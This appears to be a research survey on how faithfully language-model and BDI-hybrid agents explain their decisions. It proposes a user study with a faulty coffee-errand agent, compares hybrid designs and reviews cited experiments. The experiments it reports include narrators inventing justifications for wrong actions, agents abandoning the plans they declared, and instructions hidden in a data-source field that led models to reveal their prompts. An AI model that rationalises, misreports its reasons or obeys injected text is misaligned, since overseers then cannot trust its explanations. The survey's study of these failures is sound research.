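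The result may also depend on which behaviour the model has to explain. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for unexpected behaviour in models' responses to real users' prompts. For example, in 26 of 30 responses, Gemma 3 27B stated the wrong range for a short piece of code that produces random numbers. When the researchers renamed the two inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made this mistake in only 1 of 30. The original names had apparently led the model to expect a range that the code didn't produce.

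The researchers collected thousands of such cases, each with several edits to the prompt and their measured effects. Other models then had to predict whether a given edit would change the behaviour. They did no better with any of three tools that read a network's internal activity than with the conversation alone. The researchers also trained models to write explanations based on the results of such experiments. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations confidently described specific experiments and often got the outcomes wrong.

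Karvonen and colleagues had more success with a narrower question. They trained models to say whether a particular edit would have changed their response. The models improved substantially, even on prompts from a source not used in training, and did about as well as a stronger model that saw only the conversation. A different model trained on the same data predicted just as well, so the improvement probably didn't come from self-knowledge. Mayne and colleagues did find that self-explanations removed a slightly larger share of errors than other models' explanations, by 2 to 4 percentage points.

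The two studies tested different explanations and different behaviour. Mayne and colleagues used routine decisions about patients, employees and customers, in which a model often applies an ordinary criterion and can state it. Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviour because it seemed odd. If Wang, Calandra and Klös are right that people mostly want explanations when they are surprised, Karvonen and colleagues' cases are closer to the ones in which users would ask for an explanation.

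### A study with faulty agents and false explanations

A better user study needs to include some agents that don't deserve trust and some explanations that are false. The coffee errand can provide both. A user tells two language-model agents to get good coffee as cheaply as possible, which means going to Ann's office if she is in and to the shop if she is out. The sound agent does this, while the faulty agent goes wherever a colleague most recently recommended in a message. On the first day, Ann is out and a colleague's message recommends the shop, so both agents go there.

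Participants see this first errand with one of two explanations:

- "I went to the shop because Ann was out and you like good coffee."
- "I went to the shop because a colleague's message recommended it."

The first is true only of the sound agent, and the second only of the faulty one. Because each sentence serves as both a true and a false explanation, the true and false explanations match in length and style. The researchers must confirm beforehand that each agent's choice depends on the factor they say it does, by rerunning the agent with Ann's presence or the message changed.

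Participants then predict where the agent will go on other days.

| New situation | Sound agent | Faulty agent |
|---|---|---|
| Ann is in, and a message praises the shop | Office | Shop |
| Ann is out, and a message praises the kitchen | Shop | Kitchen |
| Ann is in, and a message praises the office | Office | Office |

Participants who believe a true explanation will get all three situations right, while those who believe a false one will get the first two wrong. The third situation can't distinguish the agents, but it shows whether participants are paying attention.

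The study also needs a group that gets no explanation and a group that gets whatever explanation the agent writes. Comparing these two groups shows whether the agent's own explanation helps. The groups given true and false explanations show how much an explanation could help or harm on the same task. Each person should be in only one group, so that nobody becomes more confident merely from seeing a question twice.

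After each prediction, participants also decide whether to let the agent go ahead or to check its choice first. This replaces the general question about trust with a decision that can be right or wrong. Suppose the results were as follows (the figures are invented):

| | Let the sound agent go ahead | Let the faulty agent go ahead | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 60% | 60% | 60% |
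| True explanation | 80% | 30% | 55% |
| Agent's own explanation | 85% | 85% | 85% |

The agent's own explanations would have ranked first in a study that measured only average trust or used only the sound agent. The true explanations would have ranked below no explanation at all on average trust, but only they helped people tell the agents apart.

The study would have to be larger than most of the earlier ones. The researchers would need about 1,450 predictions per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 61% to 66% in correct predictions. They would need more if each person made many predictions, because one person's answers tend to be similar. They would also need many different errands, since results in the older studies often changed from one scenario to the next. Language models could help screen out questions that are too easy or too hard, but the results would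 have to come from people.

An explanation can help people predict an agent's choices without identifying what caused them, so the new situations must also separate factors that usually occur together, as the first two in the table do.

### Which older findings to test again

The preference for valuings is the most urgent finding to retest. It was the largest effect in the survey about SAM, and valuings are the reasons a language model is most likely to get wrong, since models' stated preferences often don't match their choices. An explanation such as "I chose this because speed matters most to you" is pleasant to read but hard to check. A new study could show some people such a statement, offer the agent a slower option with some other advantage, and test whether those people predict its choice better than people who hadn't read the statement.

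Researchers should test the trust advantage of contrastive explanations with faulty agents. People may trust a short answer because it leaves out irrelevant reasons or because it leaves out the reason that would have revealed the fault. Researchers should also retest whether full explanations lower confidence. If confidence falls only for the faulty agent, developers would have a reason to keep the longer explanations, even though Winikoff's results seem to be evidence against them.

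The link between surprise and wanting an explanation is a finding about people, so it will probably hold for any kind of agent. The usefulness ratings from the same kitchen study are less likely to carry over to language-model agents. People gave the highest scores to explanations that named the deciding circumstances, which the researchers knew because they had written the scenarios. A language-model agent can name equally specific circumstances that had no effect on its choice, and people might rate those explanations just as useful.

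The results on goals and beliefs are less urgent to retest, because they depend largely on what the listener already knows. A novice who can guess an agent's goal will probably still want to hear its beliefs. But "I believed the file was unused" may reassure a novice who can't check it and alarm an expert who can. A retest should therefore include both kinds of user, as well as some beliefs that the agent did not act on.

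## Agents that combine explicit goals and plans with a language model

Some researchers try to make an agent's explanations true through its design, by building it partly as a BDI program and partly as a language model. At least some of the agent's reasons are then data that a program reads. Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, report that dozens of new frameworks for adding machine learning to BDI agents appear every year. They also warn that many developers of learned agents now ignore beliefs, goals and intentions, because a model can behave competently without them.

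These agents differ in which part makes the decision, and this is the difference that matters for explanation. In a translator design, a BDI program decides and a language model puts its messages into words. In an author design, a language model supplies beliefs, goals or plans, and a fixed interpreter acts on them. In a label-only design, a language model does everything and prints its output under BDI headings. Any of these agents can tell a user "I believed Ann was out, so I went to the shop", so the user can't tell from the wording which design produced it.

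### A language model as translator

In *Let Me Talk to You!* (2025), Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando describe ChatBDI, which lets people chat with existing Jason programs without changing their source code. When a user types a message, ChatBDI finds the item in the agent's vocabulary that is closest in meaning. A language model then classifies the message as a statement, a question or a request, and rewrites it in the agents' formal message language. If nothing in the vocabulary is close enough, the user sees "Message not understood". The language model also translates the agents' replies into everyday language.

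If the coffee agent worked this way, a trip to the shop would involve the following links. "Logged" marks a link made by the program's own rules, so it can be proved from a log. "Model" marks a link inside the language model.

```
"Get me a coffee, please"    -> goal getCoffee        model
door sensor reads "locked"   -> AnnInOffice deleted   logged
beliefs and plan library     -> shop plan chosen      logged
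shop plan                    -> goto(shop)            logged
recorded reasons             -> sentence for the user model
```

The decision is as easy to explain as any BDI agent's, but the language model may mistranslate what goes into the agent or what comes out. Gatti and colleagues tested the translation of input with small open models on a laptop. On average, the models classified the type of message correctly 63.6% of the time and got the content exactly right 25.2% of the time. The best model for content reached 45%. Some errors were only in capitalization or quotation marks, and larger models would probably do better. A mistranslated request makes the agent pursue a goal the user didn't ask for, even though its log will still contain a valid explanation of what it did.

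Gatti and colleagues warn that translation in the other direction, from the agent to the user, may distort the agent's intent, but they did not measure its accuracy. Users depend on this translation for explanations. ChatBDI also explains the agent's plans rather than its past actions. If a user asks the beer-fetching robot how it handles a request for beer, the robot returns the relevant plans from its library and the language model describes them. The user learns what the robot would do in various circumstances, but not why it refused a beer last night. To explain the refusal, the language model would need the time-stamped reasons that AgentSpeaX derives.

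#### What goes wrong when a language model narrates

In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested language-model explanations of an agent whose beliefs anyone can read. The agent, which is not a BDI program, tracks electricity demand on the German grid and adjusts generation. Its belief is a probability distribution over the level, trend and volatility of demand. At each hourly step, a language model received the agent's previous belief, the new reading, the updated belief, a forecast and the chosen action, then wrote one sentence explaining the action. The researchers used GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and a Gemini model, all much older than current models.

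| Trigger | Diagnostic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add 600 megawatts to each demand reading for ten steps | Does the explanation question the readings? | 0 of 30 explanations did |
| Ask about actions that went the wrong way, presented as deliberate choices | Does the explanation justify the action? | 16 of 20 for GPT-4o and for Claude, 19 of 20 for Gemini |
| Hide instructions in the text that names a reading's source | Does the model follow them? | All three revealed earlier parts of the prompt, and some followed other instructions |

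The false readings moved the agent's belief by up to 490 megawatts, about 0.9% of the grid's capacity. In one case, GPT-4o explained that the agent had raised generation because demand of 52,780 megawatts was above the forecast of 52,300. Real demand was 52,180, below the forecast. The explanation is still faithful, because the agent acted on the false reading, just as the coffee agent might act on a faulty sensor. GPT-4o didn't flag the reading as false, but it is uncertain whether this counts as a failure, because the researchers didn't check whether a simple statistical test would have detected such a small change.

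The models' justifications of wrong actions are a clearer failure of faithfulness. The reasons given were saving costs, smoothing demand or following the forecast. But the agent chooses actions by a score that the models did not have, so these reasons were guesses. Checking the cited figures against a log would not have revealed this, because the figures were correct.

How often this happens is less clear. The prompt asked why the agent had chosen the action, which implies there was a good reason, and told the model to leave out the maths. Raval and colleagues also settled their definition of a wrong action only after the experiment, and their logs don't record how they picked the 20 cases for each model. The direction of the error is unsurprising, though, because *Explaining decisions one conversation at a time* lists conflict avoidance among the risks of using language models as explainers,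 along with hallucination and oversimplification.

A translator design can reduce the guessing by giving the language model only the reasons the BDI explanation function derived, instead of the agent's whole state. The software can also show those reasons beside the model's sentence, so the user can see whether the model added any.

### A language model as author

In *Exploiting GenAI for Plan Generation in BDI Agents* (2025), Ciatto, Aguzzi and colleagues let a language model write plans for an AgentSpeak interpreter. When the agent has a goal but no usable plan for it, the software sends the model the agent's goals, beliefs and available actions, with descriptions of what they mean. It converts the reply into plans and adds them to the library. In their example, an agent on a grid has to reach its home, and two of the plans a good model might write are:

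```
+!reach(Obj) : there_is(Obj, Dir)    <- move(Dir)
+!reach(Obj) : not there_is(Obj, _)  <- ?random_free_dir(Dir);

move(Dir); !reach(Obj)
```

The first plan moves the agent to an object it can see nearby. The second picks a free direction at random, moves and tries again. The model is allowed to introduce new goals and beliefs but not new actions. Here it has introduced the goal `random_free_dir`, so the software has to prompt it for another plan to achieve that goal.

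Suppose the coffee agent worked this way and a language model also read the notes people leave on their doors:

```
note: "Back at three"        -> AnnInOffice deleted   model
goal, actions, descriptions  -> shop plan written     model
beliefs and plan library     -> shop plan chosen      logged
shop plan                    -> goto(shop)            logged
```

An engineer can prove from the log that the agent went to the shop because the shop plan's condition was true and the agent had no belief that Ann was in, but can't prove from it why the model took the note to mean that Ann was out, or why it gave the shop plan that condition. If the plan were hand-written, the engineer could ask the programmer about the condition, but asking the language model would only produce a self-explanation.

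A generated plan can also make a faithful explanation misleading. In the grid experiment, plans written by DeepSeek V3 contained an average of 1.6 invented beliefs per run. If a model writes a plan with the condition "not pathDangerous" but nothing in the agent ever adds a `pathDangerous` belief, the interpreter will always treat the condition as true. The explanation "I had no belief that the path was dangerous" would then be faithful but misleading, because the agent could never have had that belief. GPT-4.1's plans got the agent home in all five runs, but on average they used one existing goal per run in a way that didn't match its description. An explanation that named this goal would describe the program accurately but give the wrong idea of what the goal means.

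*Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes NatBDI, a variation in which developers write plans in simplified English and the agent's beliefs are ordinary sentences. A language model judges whether the beliefs satisfy a plan's condition. The log can show the condition and the judgement, but not what led the model to that judgement.

### A language model under BDI labels

*From Blueprint to Reality* (2026) simulates how people respond to things such as new technology. It defines each simulated person's action by a formula:

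`Act ← BDI(f, B, D, I, S, M)`

B, D and I are the person's belief, desire and intention; S describes their place in society; and M is their memory. The formula resembles a BDI interpreter, but f is a language model, and nothing in the formula requires the action to fit the belief.

Another system makes the agent write out its beliefs before it plans. In an example from *Seeing Isn't Believing* (2026), an agent holding an apple stands in front of a closed fridge and has to put the apple inside. One version of the agent must first describe the current state of its surroundings. This description may well help the agent act sensibly, but it affects the action only as text that the model reads, like any other reasoning trace.

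For a label-only coffee agent, the links are:

```
note: "Back at three"        -> BELIEF: Ann is out            model
context so far               -> DESIRE: good coffee           model
context so far               -> INTENTION: go to the shop     model
context so far               -> goto(shop)                    model
```

A log can prove that the model wrote these lines in this order and that the software then carried out the command, but not that any line led to the next.

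The link from intention to action is especially doubtful in long tasks. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had three models write a plan and then work through the task in an ordinary agent loop. They counted a plan as kept if the agent carried out all its checkable steps in order, even with other actions in between. Depending on the model and the type of task, agents kept 12% to 68% of their plans. For plans of more than ten steps, no model kept more than 33% on any type of task. This measure is strict, because one skipped step counts as a failure even if the agent had a good reason to skip it. Still, a user who reads the plan as a list of the agent's intentions will often be wrong.

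The researchers also built executors, programs that control the order in which the model works on the steps. These raised the success rate from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. The executors follow the declared structure by design, so a reader can use a log to prove why one step followed another, but not why the model chose a particular command within a step.

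### Lawton's agent: explicit steps, implicit choices

Some agents don't fit neatly into one design. Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson (2026), in *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning*, describe an agent with stored beliefs, a desire, an intention and a plan library, all written by a language model. ("Self-aware" means that its prompts tell the model how the software will use each output.) One of its test questions asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at his record pace. The agent's first search involves these links:

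```
question                     -> beliefs and goal              model
goal, beliefs, plan library  -> plan matched or written       model
dependencies between steps   -> next step: find his pace      logged
step description             -> web search and its wording    model
search results               -> belief named "denominator"    model
"denominator" exists         -> step counts as done           logged
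```

Ordinary code reads the dependencies between steps and usually decides whether a step has succeeded. It also checks whether the agent has met its overall goal, although it stops early if any step prints a final answer. In these respects, the agent is an author design. But the language model chooses the tools, and it chooses the plan by reading the whole library in one prompt, so those parts are closer to a label-only design. A statement such as "I chose this plan because the task requires a ratio" has the form of a BDI explanation, but no interpreter tested whether the task required a ratio.

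The check on each step is also weaker than it looks, because about 90% of the conditions only require a belief with a certain name to exist, whatever its value. In one run, the agent searched for the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and answered 0.000356, when the correct answer was 17. A belief called "denominator" would pass the check even if it contained the speed of light.

Using the small model Qwen3-8B, the agent answered 5 of 53 questions correctly in a single attempt, and adding 52 saved plans did not change its score. Lawton and colleagues mainly blame unreliable web searches and poor choice of tools. They did not test the same model without the BDI structure, so the results don't show whether the structure helped.

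### Testing whether a field does any work

An engineer can test whether a labelled belief or goal affects what the agent does by saving the agent's state just before a decision, changing only that belief or goal, and letting the agent continue. The belief or goal works as labelled if the action changes in the way the label implies. For example, changing a belief to "Ann is in her office" should make the agent go to her office, not just do something different.

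This necessity test checks whether the belief field matters, not whether Ann's absence does, so the engineer has to leave the note on Ann's door as it is. To test whether her absence matters, the engineer has to change that information everywhere it appears, including in the note.

Suppose an author design has a language model that reads the note and the user's messages, then fills in two fields:

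```
AnnInOffice: false
userWants:   strong coffee
```

The engineer changes `AnnInOffice` to true, and the agent goes to the office every time, even though the note still reads "Back at three". The engineer then changes `userWants` to "cheap coffee", and the agent's behavior stays the same, because no plan or ranking refers to that field. The explanation "I went to the shop because you wanted strong coffee" would therefore be false. The engineer could have discovered this by reading the interpreter's code, without running the agent.

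With the label-only agent, only reruns can provide the answer. The engineer reruns it ten times for each edit (the results are invented):

| Edit | Shop | Office | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief changed to "Ann is in", old intention kept | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Belief changed, model writes a new intention | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Belief and door note changed, model writes a new intention | 1 | 9 | 0 |
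| Intention changed to "go to the kitchen" | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The intention line clearly controls the action. The belief line has at most a modest effect, and only when the model can revise its intention. Ann's absence affects the action mostly because the model reads the note directly. If the engineer had tried only the second row, the belief would have seemed to have no effect, because the old intention still determined the action. The engineer should therefore run the test both with the later fields kept and with the model free to rewrite them.

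Experiments on real models suggest that a written belief can have too little effect or too much. *Computation, Not Memory*, the study of agents that move locked and unlocked files, tested an agent that received an accurate table of every file's state but wrote no reasoning. The table did not help as much as the agent's own reasoning. In another test, the agent's notes correctly described a file as unlocked, but a later event locked it. Without new reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases when its notes were in the context and in 10 when they weren't. The outdated belief affected the model's actions, but nothing made the model update it.

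Even a field that passes the test may not be the only cause of the action. *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which strengthening a model's internal representation of a belief it had not acted on could reverse its final answer, even when the written text stayed the same. The same printed beliefs can therefore precede different actions.

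### Whether the structure is worth its cost

In a 2026 paper, Montese, Alvarez-Napagao and Gimenez-Abalos argue that language-model components affect how reliable an agent's explanations are, and that some designs limit which questions anyone can answer reliably. They also think relying on language models to explain agents is "polluting the definition of explanation".

In support of the first concern, Montese (2026) argues in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that language models learn to predict text instead of learning what it means. The causal link between their input and output is therefore, on this view, too unreliable to support explanations in terms of purpose. This argument is weak as it stands, because the output of a network trained to predict text can still depend on its input in a regular way, as the experiments with swapped reasoning show.

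The claim about which questions can be answered is stronger. Montese describes a ladder of questions about an agent, in which each level contains the causes of the level below. One can ask why the agent chose an action, why it was following that plan, and why it gave one desire priority over another. The designer's intentions are at the top. With a translator design, one can answer the first three questions from the log, provided that the program recorded its choices. With an author design, one can explain why the agent chose a plan from its library, but not why the plan contains those steps. With a label-only design, one can't answer any of these questions without experiments. The critique therefore applies to particular links, not equally to every agent that uses a language model.

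The best argument for hybrids is that they help engineers locate mistakes. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) argues that a language model may propose beliefs and draft plans, but that explicit rules should decide which ones the agent adopts and when it revises them. This design doesn't explain the model's proposals, but if the coffee agent goes to the shop while Ann is at her desk, an engineer can use the log to trace the mistake to the model's reading of the door note. The engineer can then test how the model reads a hundred other notes without rerunning the whole errand.

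The drawback depends on who writes the plans. If programmers write them by hand, the agent can do only what the programmers foresaw. A small library of plans can still be useful in a narrow setting. Lawton and colleagues cite a result in which 13 hand-written plans greatly improved NatBDI's performance on simulated science tasks. But nobody could write a plan for every fault that a coding agent might have to repair.

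Generated plans remove some of that work and make the agent more flexible, but Ciatto and colleagues still expect programmers to write the initial plans and describe what each goal, belief and action means. The quality of the plans varied a lot between models. In only five runs per model, GPT-4.1 got the agent home all five times, Claude 3.7 three times, DeepSeek V3 twice and Gemini 2.5 Pro once. Newer models would probably do better on such a simple task.

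Generated plans are also harder to cite. Winikoff and colleagues object that they lack a stable structure, but this is only partly true of an author design, because once the software has converted and stored a plan, the interpreter can run and log it like any other. However, if the model writes new plans for each run, Monday's shop plan and Tuesday's may have different conditions, so an explanation of one trip is of little use for understanding the next. Saving the plans helps, but Lawton's agent periodically has the model revise its library, so its log would have to keep the version of the plan that the agent was using when it acted.

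Finally, enforcing a plan is an advantage only if the plan is good. Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs by programming agents and found that they performed worse with a poor plan than with no plan. Those agents were free to depart from the plan, whereas an interpreter would have made them follow it to the end unless a step failed or someone had written a rule for abandoning it.
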